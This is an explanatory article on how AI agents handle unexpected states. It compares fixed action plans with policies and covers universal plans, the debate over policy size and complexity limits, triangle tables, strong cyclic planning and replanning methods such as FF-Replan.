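# How learned AI agents cope with unexpected states, compared with planned action sequences

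## Plans, policies and what it means to cover a state

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to reach a goal, such as a warehouse robot, a program that plays a video game or a language model that operates a computer. Designers can settle an agent's behaviour in advance by computing a plan, a list of actions to carry out in order, or they can give it a policy, a rule that picks an action for whatever situation the agent is in. Research on plans drew mostly on mathematical logic. Research on policies came from the study of decisions under uncertainty, which expanded in the 1950s (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, 2024). Learned agents usually have policies. Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward, and imitation learning produces one from records of someone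 else's behaviour.

The difference matters most when something unexpected happens. A plan suits the course of events it was computed for. A policy seems to offer more protection because it gives an action in any situation, but that action may be bad.

### States, actions and transitions

A state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next and which action is best. The textbook by Ghallab and colleagues uses a running example of robots that move containers between loading docks. The state in that example includes each robot's location and cargo, and the container on top of each pile. An action is something the agent can do, and a transition is the change of state that follows. In a deterministic model, taking action a in state s leads to exactly one next state, written γ(s, a). In a probabilistic model, the same action can have several outcomes, and Pr(s′ | s, a) is the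 chance of ending up in s′.

Whether a description captures the state depends on which variables the modeller includes. If an instrument's next reading depends on its last three, a description with only the latest reading is not enough to predict the next one, but adding the two earlier readings as variables fixes this. Ghallab and colleagues conclude that the Markov property, that the present state suffices to predict what comes next, belongs to the model and not to the world. An agent that cannot observe the whole state needs a policy based on its history of observations.

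### Plans, policies and feedback

A plan is a finite sequence of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩. Applied to a start state s₀, it produces s₁ = γ(s₀, a₁), then s₂ = γ(s₁, a₂) and so on. This chain of states is the expected path, and the plan solves the problem if the path ends in a goal state. The calculation relies on a model, and Ghallab and colleagues think a model is very unlikely to fit its environment perfectly. Hardware may fail, the agent's information may be wrong, or an outside event may intervene.

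A policy assigns an action π(s) to each state s. LaValle (2020), in *Defining a plan*, explains the advantage: nobody may be able to say which state comes next, but for every state that could come, the action is already settled. A fixed sequence of K steps is then a special case in which the action depends only on the number of the step. It is adequate as long as the future states are predictable. (LaValle uses the word "plan" for both. Other authors write "reactive plan" or "feedback control law" where this text has "policy".)

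Engineers describe the same contrast as open-loop and closed-loop control. An open-loop controller issues commands without measuring their results, like an oven on a timer. A closed-loop controller measures the result of each command and bases the next one on it, like a thermostat. McDermott (1992), in *Transformational Planning of Reactive Behavior*, held that open-loop control is feasible only when the controller has an excellent model of the world. Ghallab and colleagues call it "too brittle" for an open, changing environment. Some methods fall between the two. For example, the simplest routine in their textbook for running a plan observes the state before each action and reports a failure if the next action is impossible there. This check catches some deviations but doesn't give the agent an action to respond with.

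A policy does not have to include every state. Ghallab and colleagues define it as a function on some subset of the states, which allows partial policies. *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) explains that these are useful because, when the start state is known, planning for states that can never occur is wasted effort. For example, if a factory starts without the material for two of its products, those products can never become ready, and the planner can drop the variables that track them. Dropping variables saves considerable time and memory, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables and a full table of actions soon becomes too large to store.

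A partial policy should include every state that can occur while the agent follows it. Ghallab and colleagues call a policy closed if each of those states has an action, is a goal or permits no action. They call it safe if the policy also leaves a path to the goal from each of them, in which case the agent reaches the goal with probability 1. A dead end is a state from which no policy can reach the goal. Dead ends are easy to recognise when no action is available, and harder when the agent can keep acting. The textbook's example is a slot machine with three reels, each showing a, b or c, on which the player wants three b's or three c's. Once two reels match, only the remaining reel can turn. A player with two a's can keep pulling the arm but can no longer win.

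### Having an action and having a good one

A policy can be defined on every state but choose good actions in only a few. This is easy to miss with learned policies, because a neural network returns an output for any input of the right size, including inputs unlike anything in its training data.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a way to define competence precisely. Let v\*(s) be the total reward that the best possible policy would collect on average from state s onward, and let v_π(s) be the same average for the agent's own policy. The agent performs well in s if v\*(s) − v_π(s) stays below a small threshold. They also require the agent's own estimate of its future reward to be accurate. Coverage is the set of states in which the agent is competent in roughly this sense, meaning that it acts well enough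 to reach its goal if the goal is still reachable.

Which states a learner becomes competent in depends heavily on which ones it visits. A policy's visitation distribution is the share of time the agent spends in each state over a very large number of runs, and it differs between policies in the same environment. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, point out that an agent facing the same single task in training and in testing needs to act optimally only in the states that the optimal policy visits. Once it has found that policy, learning to act well in other states does not improve its score on that task. This explains why an agent can train successfully and still act badly in many other states.

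### A corridor with side cells

An example is a corridor that an agent can cross in ten steps. In each corridor cell, the action "forward" works with probability 0.95. Otherwise, the agent is knocked into the side cell next to its current cell. From there, the action "back" returns it to the same corridor cell, and every other action leaves it where it is. The environment has 21 states: ten corridor cells, ten side cells and the goal.

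The obvious plan is to repeat "forward" ten times. It succeeds if no knock occurs, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. After a knock, the agent pushes against a wall for the remaining commands.

A longer list does better, even without feedback. "Forward" ten times, then "back", then "forward" ten times again succeeds with a probability of about 0.90, because it can recover from one knock. This works only because extra commands are harmless here. "Forward" has no effect in a side cell, and the run ends at the goal. In a kitchen or on a road, an extra command could do a lot of damage.

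Now consider a policy with "forward" in every corridor cell and "back" in every side cell. Let V be the average number of steps that the agent needs to advance by one cell. It always spends one step on "forward". With probability 0.05 it spends another on "back" and then stands where it began, with V steps still to go on average. Hence

V = 1 + 0.05 × (1 + V), so V = 1.05 / 0.95 ≈ 1.105.

Ten cells take about 11.05 steps on average. This calculation applies the recursive equation that Ghallab and colleagues give for the expected cost of a policy, in which the value of a state equals the cost of the next action plus the average value of the states it can lead to. The agent eventually arrives with probability 1, but no fixed number of steps guarantees arrival.

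A third agent learned its policy from records of runs in which no knock happened. The records contain only corridor cells, where the right action is always "forward". Its network also returns an action in the side cells. Suppose that action is "forward" as well. The agent observes its state at every step, so it runs in closed loop, and it has an action for all 20 states that require a decision. But it reaches the goal with probability 0.60, the same as the ten-step plan. In the textbook's terms, its policy is closed but unsafe, even though the corridor contains no dead end.

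The visitation distribution makes this failure easy to overlook. An agent following the policy that returns from the side cells spends one step in 21 there, or just under 5% of its time. A step-by-step check of the third agent's choices against that policy's would therefore find over 95% of them correct, even though the third agent fails in 40% of its runs.

The agent's weakness in the side cells also lowers its chance of arriving from everywhere else. "Forward" is the right choice in every corridor cell, yet the agent's chance of arriving is 0.95 from the last cell, 0.77 from five steps away and 0.60 from the start. A measure of competence based on future reward reflects this decline, but one based on single actions does not.

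### Kinds of unexpected state

An agent can meet an unexpected state even when its environment has not changed. The side cells are such states for the third agent, because knocks were always possible but its training records contained none. *Bad Habits* (2023) and *Breaking Habits* (2025) use the term out-of-trajectory generalization for acting well on unfamiliar paths through the same environment. Both papers attribute some failures to generalize in this way to habits, which are shortcuts that work only on the agent's usual path.

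More exploration can, in principle, close such gaps. Weltevrede and colleagues call a state reachable if some sequence of actions leads to it with nonzero probability during training. An agent could practise in every reachable state until it acted optimally in each. It might do so by memorisation alone, so they doubt that "generalisation" is the best word for this. For coverage, it matters little whether the agent memorises or generalises, as long as practice in every state is feasible.

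A change in the environment produces another kind of unexpected state. *Breaking Habits* lists changes that may affect the rewards, the agent's observations or how actions lead to new states. In the corridor, someone might repaint the walls or wax the floor, which would make knocks more frequent. Weltevrede and colleagues describe a grid task with a new background colour. Because no action alters the background, the agent could never have met the new colour by exploring, however long it trained.

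Witty and colleagues showed that a small change to the starting state can sharply reduce a trained agent's reward. They rebuilt Amidar, an Atari game in which the player walks along a grid of line segments, avoiding enemies and earning reward the first time it crosses each segment. When a trained agent started from its usual position with one segment already filled in, its reward fell by an order of magnitude, even though it was at least as close to completing the level as before. In further tests with a few filled segments or a different starting position, the agent mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had crossed any segment. The rules of the game were the same in all these tests. The researchers treat rule changes as a separate problem, because under unchanged rules an agent can at least get back to states it knows.

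The difference between an unvisited state and a changed environment depends on what was possible in training. If an agent trained in a corridor without knocks and could have entered the side cells but never did, those cells are merely unvisited. A tester who then adds knocks changes the environment, and so tests the agent on unvisited states and a changed environment at once.

Finally, a state may be missing from the agent's description of the world. Suppose the agent in the corridor receives only its distance from the start. The fourth corridor cell and the side cell beside it then look the same, so no rule based on distance alone can assign "forward" to one and "back" to the other. Practice in the side cells does not help if the description does not distinguish them from the corridor. A rule based on the history of observations might help, because a distance that stays the same after "forward"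 is a sign of a knock.

Witty and colleagues divide the states that a modeller has specified into those that the agent's own policy visits, those that another policy could reach and those that no policy can reach from the start. Their classification does not cover states that the modeller left out. Ghallab and colleagues acknowledge that even an agent with a complete plan may run into problems that its model lacks. For rare events of this sort, such as a component failure, they recommend separate methods of diagnosis and recovery instead of a larger model of the agent's actions.

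### What recovery can mean

In its plain sense, recovery means reaching the goal after leaving the expected path. It can also mean restoring an earlier position or repairing damage. Suppose the agent in the corridor is carrying a glass of water and a knock spills it. When the agent steps back out of the side cell, it restores an earlier position. If it still gets to the end of the corridor, it has recovered in the plain sense, but the water is still on the floor. Mopping it up would repair the damage.

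Engineers who monitor machines often use "repair" to mean restoration. Ghallab and colleagues describe Livingstone, a diagnostic program for a spacecraft, which searches for the least demanding commands that will return the craft to a nominal state, one in which its components function normally. Similarly, McDermott's programming language for robots lets a programmer protect a condition, such as the robot holding a box during a trip. If the condition becomes false, a "repair" routine tries to make it true again, and if the routine fails, that part of the program fails too. "Plan repair", by contrast, means revising the list of actions, which leaves the world as it is.

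An agent can return to its earlier position, reach the goal or clean up a spill without doing the other two. If a second door led from the side cell to the goal, the agent could reach the goal without returning to its earlier position. It could also arrive with an empty glass, or mop the floor and still be in the side cell. How much the spill matters depends on how the designer wrote the goal. If the goal is only to be at the end of the corridor, a policy that spills the water on every run and never mops it up counts as fully competent.

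## Whether a response can be stored for every state

The policy that crosses the corridor from any cell needs only 20 actions, one for each state other than the goal, so a designer could quickly write them all down. In 1987 Marcel Schoppers proposed that robots in general could have such a policy, with a program to compute the actions. Researchers then disputed whether the policy would fit in any memory.

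### Universal plans

A classical planning problem specifies a start state and a goal. The problems in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) specify only a goal condition, such as one block standing on another. The planner therefore cannot assume a single course of events and has to prepare a reaction for every situation that might come up. The result, which Schoppers called a universal plan, is a policy that maps each state to an operator, which is an action plus a description of when it is possible and what it changes.

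Until then, people had programmed reactive robots by hand. Schoppers's planner built the policy automatically from descriptions of the operators. He also described a universal plan as a compact representation of every classical plan for the same goal, because the environment's behaviour determines which part of it the robot carries out. In one of his examples, a baby wanders around a table of blocks and sometimes knocks them down or moves them. A universal plan has an entry for any arrangement the baby leaves.

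In Schoppers's dissertation, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (1989), the robot starts with only descriptions of its actions. It can find something to do in most situations, but its choice may come too late and be seriously wrong. Schoppers called this stage "muddling along". The planner then adds rules that help the robot avoid pitfalls.

The proposal assumes that sensors reveal the state, that the description of the actions is correct, and that the finished policy is small enough to store. Matthew Ginsberg disputed the last assumption.

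### The counting argument

In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg (1989) ignored the effort of working out the right actions in advance and considered only the size of the finished policy. He assumed that the agent has n yes/no sensors, that their readings determine the right action, and that every combination of readings can occur, which gives 2ⁿ states.

Almost all policies for an agent with twenty yes/no sensors and two possible actions have no short description. The sensors have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states, and a policy chooses one of the two actions in each, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible policies. In any notation, there are fewer than 2^10,001 descriptions of at most 10,000 bits, and each can specify at most one policy. The share of policies with a description this short is therefore below 2^10,001 / 2^1,048,576 = 2^−1,038,575, which is one in a number with more than 312,000 digits.

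A full table for twenty features is still easy to store, taking up 128 kilobytes at one bit per state. But the table grows quickly as the number of features increases. Forty features need 137 gigabytes, and a hundred need about 1.3 × 10³⁰ bits.

Ginsberg counted circuits instead of bit strings, treating a policy as *g* two-input logic gates connected to *n* sensors and *a* actuators. There are 16 types of gate, and each connection can start at any gate or sensor, so there are at most 16^g · (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits. The number of policies is 2^(a · 2ⁿ). Setting the two equal gives the number of gates a typical policy needs, which Ginsberg put on the order of 2ⁿ. With a single actuator, the formula gives about 31,000 gates for twenty sensors and 15 billion for forty. Accepting roughly correct actions does not help much. Even a circuit that only determines whether to act at all needs on the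 order of 2ⁿ gates.

This calculation describes a typical policy, whose actions might as well have been chosen by tossing a coin in every state. A useful policy could be far shorter. Ginsberg accepted this in principle, but he thought Schoppers needed to show that short policies can handle robots' tasks, and he gave reasons to doubt it. In chess, moving one piece by a square can change the best move. Similarly, if the baby keeps moving the first block while the robot fetches the second, a sensible agent might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom. The best action depends on where the baby is and even whose baby it is, as well as on the positions of the blocks.

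Ginsberg wanted agents to do some of their reasoning at run time. But his count also applies to a planning program, which is itself a collection of gates, and a program of 10,000 bits specifies one policy just as a table does. He recognized this and answered that people evidently can figure out what to do, so a machine might imitate their methods if the environment behaves predictably. This answer is fair, but it weakens his case against storage, because predictability that allows a short planning program may also allow a short stored policy.

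### Policies with structure

The Vol. 10 No. 4 (1989) issue of *AI Magazine* published Ginsberg's article, replies by David Chapman and Schoppers, and Ginsberg's answer to both. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) pointed out that the count applies to any function with many inputs. By the same reasoning, vision would be impossible, because the computation required would grow exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision works because many conceivable images never occur and the others fall into categories that take fairly little computation to recognise. Chapman expected the relation between perception and action to have similar structure.

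Chapman tested this on a problem proposed by Ginsberg, stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks allow more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. Chapman's program, Blockhead, copies any stack it is shown. He showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and reported that it acts correctly in all of them. Its decision-making circuit has 152 gates.

The circuit works with a visual system that keeps a few markers on points of current interest in the scene. The circuit can move a marker up by one block or to a block with a given letter, and it receives information about what is under the marker. Blockhead first finds the bottom of the model stack. It then looks for another block with the same letter, clears away whatever is on top, puts the block in place and moves up to the next letter. It never records which blocks it has cleared away, because they all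 go on the table. Such a small circuit is enough because almost none of the differences between the 10⁵⁶ arrangements affect the next action.

Blockhead is weaker evidence than its 152 gates suggest. That count excludes the visual system, which took the blocks' positions directly from the simulation instead of extracting them from an image. Ginsberg had already objected to an earlier solution by Nils Nilsson, whose sensors reported how much of "fruitcake" was standing. Such sensors compute part of the decision. Chapman's markers are less open to this objection because, apart from reading letters, they perform general operations that would serve in other tasks. Blockhead also has a memory, in the positions of its markers, and may move them many times before it moves a block. It therefore computes a good deal at run time and is not a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense. Still, it shows that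 a task with an astronomical number of states can have a very short policy.

In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994), Schoppers later estimated how much a policy can shrink. He rejected Ginsberg's assumption that every combination of readings can occur. For example, if block A is on block B, it cannot also be on block C. Counting only the w possible states, he found that the size of the average policy should grow no faster than w / log w, which is still enormous. But in a world of N blocks, where w is about Nᴺ, the size of actual universal plans grows only in proportion to N³. For ten blocks, the plan size is roughly a constant times 1,000, compared with about ten billion states.

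He traced the saving to variables. One rule can say "if any block x is in the way, move x to the table" and so replace a separate rule for each block. His general estimate is that a policy with variables grows as (w / log w)ᵉ, where

e = 1 / log_p(p + (b − 1)v).

In this formula, p is the number of preconditions per operator, v is the number of those that introduce a new variable, and b is the number of objects that a variable can stand for. Without variables, v is 0 and e is 1, so the policy stays the same size. With p = 3, v = 1 and b = 10, e is about 0.44, and a policy with a billion entries would shrink to roughly 9,500.

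Schoppers's reply, *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), treats stored reactions as a cache, a collection of ready answers that saves working them out again. Each answer serves a whole class of situations. A cache uses more space to reduce the average time needed to choose an action. Schoppers thought both extremes of this trade-off undesirable, and he argued only for using more space than Ginsberg would.

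*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) distinguishes pure reactive plans, which specify an action in every situation, from cached plans, which do so only in some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg's first article had allowed that an agent might prepare for all the reasonably likely contingencies, "or even for all the vaguely likely ones". He held that in the remaining states the agent must either replan or accept the limits its designers built in. He also doubted that caching saved time where it was most needed. The only measurement he knew of showed that a decision tree cut the time to find a stored plan by about 30 per cent, and he expected most of the computing time to be spent when no stored plan applied.

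### Limits on size and running time

Jonsson and Bäckström (1996), in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, thought neither side had settled the matter rigorously. They proved that universal plans of polynomial size and running time cannot meet even a weak completeness requirement unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

A quantity is polynomial in the size n of a problem if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Exponential quantities such as 2ⁿ eventually outgrow every fixed power. The size of a universal plan includes the memory it uses while choosing an action, and its running time is the time it takes to choose one action. The weak requirement, acceptance-completeness, is that the plan covers every state that is not a dead end. From any such state, the agent must reach the goal after finitely many actions and report success. It may take a roundabout route, and it need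 not notice when the goal is unreachable.

The polynomial hierarchy is a series of classes of yes/no questions, each containing the one before. P, at the bottom, contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. The first level above it includes NP, the questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, such as whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes it true. An example at the second level is whether there is a choice x such that, for every reply y, some easily checked condition holds. Higher levels add more alternations of "there is" and "for every". The hierarchy collapses if, from some level on, further alternations add no new questions. Nobody has ruled this out, but most specialists consider it very unlikely.

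Jonsson and Bäckström's proof turns the question about formulas into a planning task. The formulas are made of clauses with three terms each, such as "x or not-y or z", and n variables allow at most 8n³ possible clauses. One set of operators fixes a variable as true or false, and another ticks off a clause once one of its terms is true. The goal is to have every clause ticked. Each formula has its own start state, in which the clauses it lacks are already ticked. The operators and the goal are the same for every formula with n variables, and no solution takes more than 8n³ + 2n actions, which is 8,020 for ten variables.

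Suppose this goal had a small, fast universal plan that met the weak requirement. Anyone could then test whether a formula can be made true by following the plan from the matching start state. The agent would reach the goal if some choice of values makes the formula true, and otherwise would run out of possible actions and give up. The test would take polynomial time and use a stored plan that depends only on n. Karp and Lipton proved in 1982 that if every problem in NP could be solved this way, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (2011) also describes this result.

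The result holds for any stored object, even one produced by unlimited preparation, so planning or training longer in advance does not avoid it. The task is hard because it has many dead ends that are difficult to recognise. No operator undoes a wrong value, and the agent can keep marking clauses as satisfied long after the goal has become unreachable.

If program size does not matter, the designer can compute a shortest solution from every state and store its first action. A decision tree that tests one feature at a time finds the stored action quickly, after at most n tests for n features, but the tree is exponentially large. If running time does not matter, the agent can instead store a planner that computes a shortest plan in each state and outputs the first action. This program has a fixed size and needs only polynomial memory, but it may take exponential time. Both methods also report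 at once when the goal is unreachable.

An agent that plans again after every action needs a planner that finds shortest plans. Suppose there are two lamps and the goal is to have the first one on. A planner that always proposes flipping the second lamp and then switching on the first gives a valid plan every time. But the agent carries out only the first action of each plan, so it will flip the second lamp forever.

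This result is stronger than Ginsberg's count in one respect, because it concerns specific tasks with a simple structure, in which operators never undo anything and have at most two preconditions. Chapman was right that tasks are not arbitrary functions, but structure alone does not guarantee a compact policy. Where a computer can find shortest plans in polynomial time, however, the stored planner is both small and fast.

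In the blocks world, acting optimally can be harder than reaching the goal. Jonsson and Bäckström cite Selman's proof that, for some blocks-world goal, no small, fast universal plan produces the shortest sequence of moves, unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time with stored advice of polynomial size. This does not contradict Schoppers's estimate of N³, because a universal plan may take a longer route.

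Later work looked for ways around the limits. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) let the agent make some choices at random. This does not help with planning problems in general, but for a restricted class they found small universal plans that choose each action quickly, though the agent may still need an enormous number of actions. According to *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022), when the agent cannot observe the whole state, even nearly optimal policies have no short descriptions in general, even with a size limit somewhat looser than polynomial, unless a related hierarchy for exponential time collapses.

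A single program for all planning tasks is even less likely to work. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (2014) proves that if one algorithm could produce a plan for every solvable task, taking only polynomial time between actions, then P would equal NP. Specialists are more confident that P does not equal NP than that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, because P = NP would itself make the hierarchy collapse.

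All these results depend on unproved assumptions, and *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) helps explain why. If computers could answer in polynomial time every question they can answer with polynomial memory, then every compactly described decision problem with a limited number of steps would have an optimal policy of polynomial size. Whether computers can do this is a famous open question, and an unconditional proof that some of these problems have no such policy would settle it.

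### Neural networks as compact policies

A neural network is a compact policy. Training adjusts its parameters to fit the states in the data, and the network then produces an action for every other state by interpolation. The network may be far smaller than the table it replaces, but the counting argument still applies to it. A network with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 1.6 trillion bits to describe. A table of two-way choices over forty yes/no features takes 1.1 trillion bits, so the count alone does not rule out any policy. With fifty features, the table is about 700 times larger than the network, and the network can represent almost none of the possible policies. Even a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has a hundred features. Chapman's reply implies that this limit matters only if the useful policies are among those the network cannot represent.

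The theorem of Jonsson and Bäckström gives a more specific limit, which applies to policies that are both small and fast. An ordinary network chooses an action in a single pass, which takes time polynomial in the network's size, so a small network is also fast. In tasks like the one with the clauses, networks of polynomial size cannot reach the goal from every state where that is possible, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. More training data would not change this. The limit on running time does not apply to an agent that searches or reasons at length before each action, but such an agent decides more slowly.

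But the theorem is about growth, and a policy is incomplete if it fails in even one state. The theorem doesn't show how many states a particular network gets wrong, or whether the agent will ever encounter them. A network might fail in one state out of a trillion, or in every state off the expected path.

Training may not find a compact policy even when one exists. A tiny network could represent the two rules that the corridor requires, but the incorrect policy "forward everywhere" fits the records of runs without knocks just as well as the correct one.

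## Replanning as a way to cover states at run time

An agent can compute actions as it needs them instead of storing one for every state. It makes a plan, checks after each action whether the plan still fits, and plans again from the current state if it doesn't. When a knock puts the agent in a side cell of the corridor, it computes "back" and the remaining "forward" commands, although nobody prepared an action for that cell.

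An agent that replans before every action is following a policy, π(s) = the first action of plan(s), where plan(s) is the plan that the planner returns for state s. This policy covers every state that the model can represent and from which the planner finds a suitable plan. Replanning uses computing time while the agent acts.

An agent can also keep its plan until something goes wrong. Its next action depends on the rest of the plan as well as on the state. Keeping the plan saves time and can prevent endless detours, such as repeatedly flipping the second lamp.

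### Triangle tables

Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute, pushed boxes between rooms. A program called STRIPS computed its plans, and another called PLANEX supervised their execution. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) recognised that making a new plan after every step would remove many execution problems, but they considered this "too costly". Instead, they stored each plan in a triangle table, together with the conditions each part depends on.

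For a plan of n steps, the table contains n + 1 overlapping sets of conditions called kernels. Kernel i lists what must be true now for steps i to n to work and reach the goal. It leaves out any condition that those steps will bring about. Kernel n + 1 is the goal.

In one of the paper's examples, the robot is in room 1 and has to fetch a box from room 2. The plan is to go through door 1 and push the box back through it.

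| Kernel | Conditions | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The box is in room 1 | Stop |
| 2 | The robot and the box are in room 2, and door 1 joins rooms 1 and 2 | Push the box through door 1 |
| 1 | The robot is in room 1, the box is in room 2, and door 1 joins them | Go through door 1 |

After each action, PLANEX checks the kernels backwards from the goal until it finds one that holds. If the robot loses the box and ends up in room 1, kernel 1 holds and the robot goes back. If someone else has already pushed the box into room 1, kernel 3 holds and the robot stops. If no kernel holds, STRIPS makes a new plan, which often needs only a few steps to rejoin the old one.

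Because a kernel mentions only the conditions that matter, even a two-step plan covers many states. Fikes and colleagues covered more states by replacing particular rooms and doors with variables. Suppose room 3 is connected only to room 2. If the robot strays into room 3, the generalised first step becomes "go through the door to the room with the box", and the robot can carry on. But if the box is in room 3, which has no door to room 1, no kernel holds and STRIPS has to plan again.

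Fritz (2005) points out in *Execution Monitoring* that each kernel is computed by working backwards from the goal through the remaining steps. Schoppers's planner used the same kind of calculation for every state, so a triangle table is like the part of a universal plan that surrounds one expected path. This kind of calculation is still in use. A blog post that shares its title with the 1972 paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, advertises a 2026 conference paper that learns policies by calculating backwards in this way and replacing objects with variables. According to the post, these policies beat the state of the art in planning.

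A triangle table does not protect the robot from errors in the model. As Fritz notes, if the model includes an effect that an action never has, PLANEX may repeat the action forever. The same kernel holds after each attempt, so the robot responds the same way.

### Deciding whether a deviation matters

Some deviations don't require a new plan. In artificial test problems, almost any difference between the expected and actual state matters, because the model contains few irrelevant details. A robot in a building, however, encounters many differences that don't affect its task. Fritz therefore separates estimating the actual state from judging whether the plan is still valid, or still the best one.

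Kernels provide a quick test of whether the rest of a plan is still valid. Another method in the survey simulates the remaining program from the new state and leaves the program unchanged if the simulation succeeds. The planner XFRM, which handles actions with random effects, projects a sample of possible futures, so it can miss a problem that doesn't occur in any future in the sample.

In *Towards probabilistic plan management*, Hiatt and Simmons (2007) base the decision to replan on the chance that a conflict in the plan will occur during execution. They also limit how far ahead the agent looks while repairing its plan. In simulation, this greatly reduced the total time spent replanning.

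### Plans with branches and loops

A designer who knows what may go wrong can write a contingent plan, with branches for different observations. In the corridor, the plan might start with "forward", continue with "forward" if the agent is in the next cell, and switch to "back" if it is in a side cell. A plan with a separate branch for every outcome soon becomes unmanageable, since n actions with two outcomes each can produce 2ⁿ branches.

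A finite tree of branches cannot guarantee success in the corridor either, because it allows for only a limited number of knocks. Branches for one knock raise the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.90, and branches for two raise it to 0.98. Only a plan with a loop, which lets the agent try again as often as necessary, raises it to 1.

*Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) classifies solutions for actions with several possible outcomes. A weak solution has some chance of reaching the goal, while a strong solution is certain to reach it. A strong cyclic solution may repeat steps, but it can always still reach the goal and stops only there. In the corridor, ten "forward" commands are a weak solution, and the policy that returns from the side cells is a strong cyclic one. No strong solution exists because the knocks could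 continue forever.

A planner can find a strong solution by starting with the set of goal states and adding any state where some action leads only to states already in the set. It repeats this until the set includes the start state or nothing more can be added. For a strong cyclic solution, it can start with every state-action pair and discard those that might lead outside the remaining set or from which the goal can't be reached. Cimatti and colleagues proved their algorithms correct and complete. Their planner, MBP, represents sets of states as logical formulas instead of listing each state.

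Other planners build strong cyclic solutions by replanning in advance. They find a plan that works if every action has a favourable outcome, then make another plan for each unfavourable outcome, and continue until they have an action for every state that can occur. If an outcome leads to a dead end, they rule out the action that caused it and plan again.

The guarantee holds only if repeated attempts eventually turn out differently. If the model represents a locked door as one that sometimes sticks, a strong cyclic policy may push it forever, just as PLANEX may repeat a useless action.

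### Policies for reachable states

When the probabilities are known, a planner can look for the policy with the lowest expected cost. The standard calculation repeatedly updates an estimate V(s) of the cost from each state to the goal:

V(s) ← minₐ [c(s, a) + Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

Here c(s, a) is the cost of the action, and the sum runs over its possible next states. Updating every state is impractical in a large problem. LAO\* and real-time dynamic programming avoid this by starting from a known state.

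LAO\* keeps a graph of the states it has examined. It follows the best policy found so far to a state it has not yet examined, adds that state's possible successors, and updates the cost estimates that depend on them. It stops when the best policy leads only to examined states and the estimates have converged. If the initial estimates never exceed the true costs, the resulting policy is optimal from the start state. In a building with many floors, LAO\* may never examine most floors if the goal is down the corridor.

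Real-time dynamic programming simulates runs from the start state. At each step it updates the current state's estimate, takes the action that looks best and draws an outcome at random. Most updates therefore go to states that the current policy visits often, and estimates for rare states improve slowly. A state that occurs once in a thousand runs is updated about once in a thousand simulations, even if a bad action there would be disastrous.

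Both methods give the agent no action for states outside the part of the problem they examined. If the agent ends up in one of these states, it can run the planner again from there.

### Model predictive control

Control engineers use replanning as a matter of routine. In model predictive control, a controller measures the state, computes the best sequence of commands over a limited horizon, carries out only the first command and repeats the calculation. With a horizon of H steps, it minimises

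c(x₀, u₀) + … + c(x_{H−1}, u_{H−1}) + F(x_H),

where x₀ is the measured state, u₀ is the first command and F estimates the cost that remains after the horizon. Since the controller computes u₀ from x₀ each time, it has a closed-loop policy, even though every sequence it computes is an open-loop plan.

A short horizon saves computing time, but the controller may detect a dead end too late to avoid it. A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall it cannot steer around needs 50 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 4 metres per second every second. A two-second horizon covers only 40 metres, so by the time the wall appears in the calculations, a collision is unavoidable, however often the controller replans. A longer horizon would prevent this, as would requiring every computed sequence to end in a state from which the car can still stop safely.

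### FF-Replan in competition

*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) applies FF, one of the very fast planners developed for problems without randomness, to problems with random outcomes. It removes the probabilities, uses FF to find a plan, and follows that plan until an unexpected state appears, then plans again from that state. It stores the state-action pairs from its plans in a table, which amounts to a partial policy that grows as the agent acts.

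The version of FF-Replan entered in the 2004 International Probabilistic Planning Competition kept only the most likely outcome of each action. A later version turned every possible outcome into a separate action, so FF could choose whichever outcome was most useful. Neither version accounts for the chance that a plan will fail.

FF-Replan won the competition, which had ten planners from seven teams. *The First Probabilistic Track of IPC* (2005), by the organisers Younes, Littman and colleagues, attributes its lead mainly to block-stacking and box-delivery problems. These made up 14 of the 20 problems in the overall ranking. A failed action might drop a block on the table or take a truck to the wrong city, but the planner could easily recover. FF-Replan had 30 attempts at each problem and succeeded every time on 12 of the 14.

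FF-Replan did much worse on the other six problems, where a program based on heuristic search came first, although a server bug inflated that program's score in one domain by letting it carry out forbidden actions. In the goal-based version of Tireworld, a car gets a flat tyre with probability 0.15 on each move and is stranded if it has no spare. The shortest route takes nine moves and passes no spare tyres, so it succeeds with probability 0.85⁹, or about 0.23. A longer route with spares succeeds with probability of about 0.57. FF-Replan reached the goal in 7 of 30 attempts, which matches the rate expected for the short route.

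FF-Replan showed a different weakness on a planning problem about aeroplanes, where passengers finish boarding with probability 1/20 on each try. The most likely outcome is that nothing happens, so FF-Replan deleted the successful outcome and was left with a problem that had no solution. It failed all 30 attempts, while the later version, which kept every outcome, succeeded in all 30.

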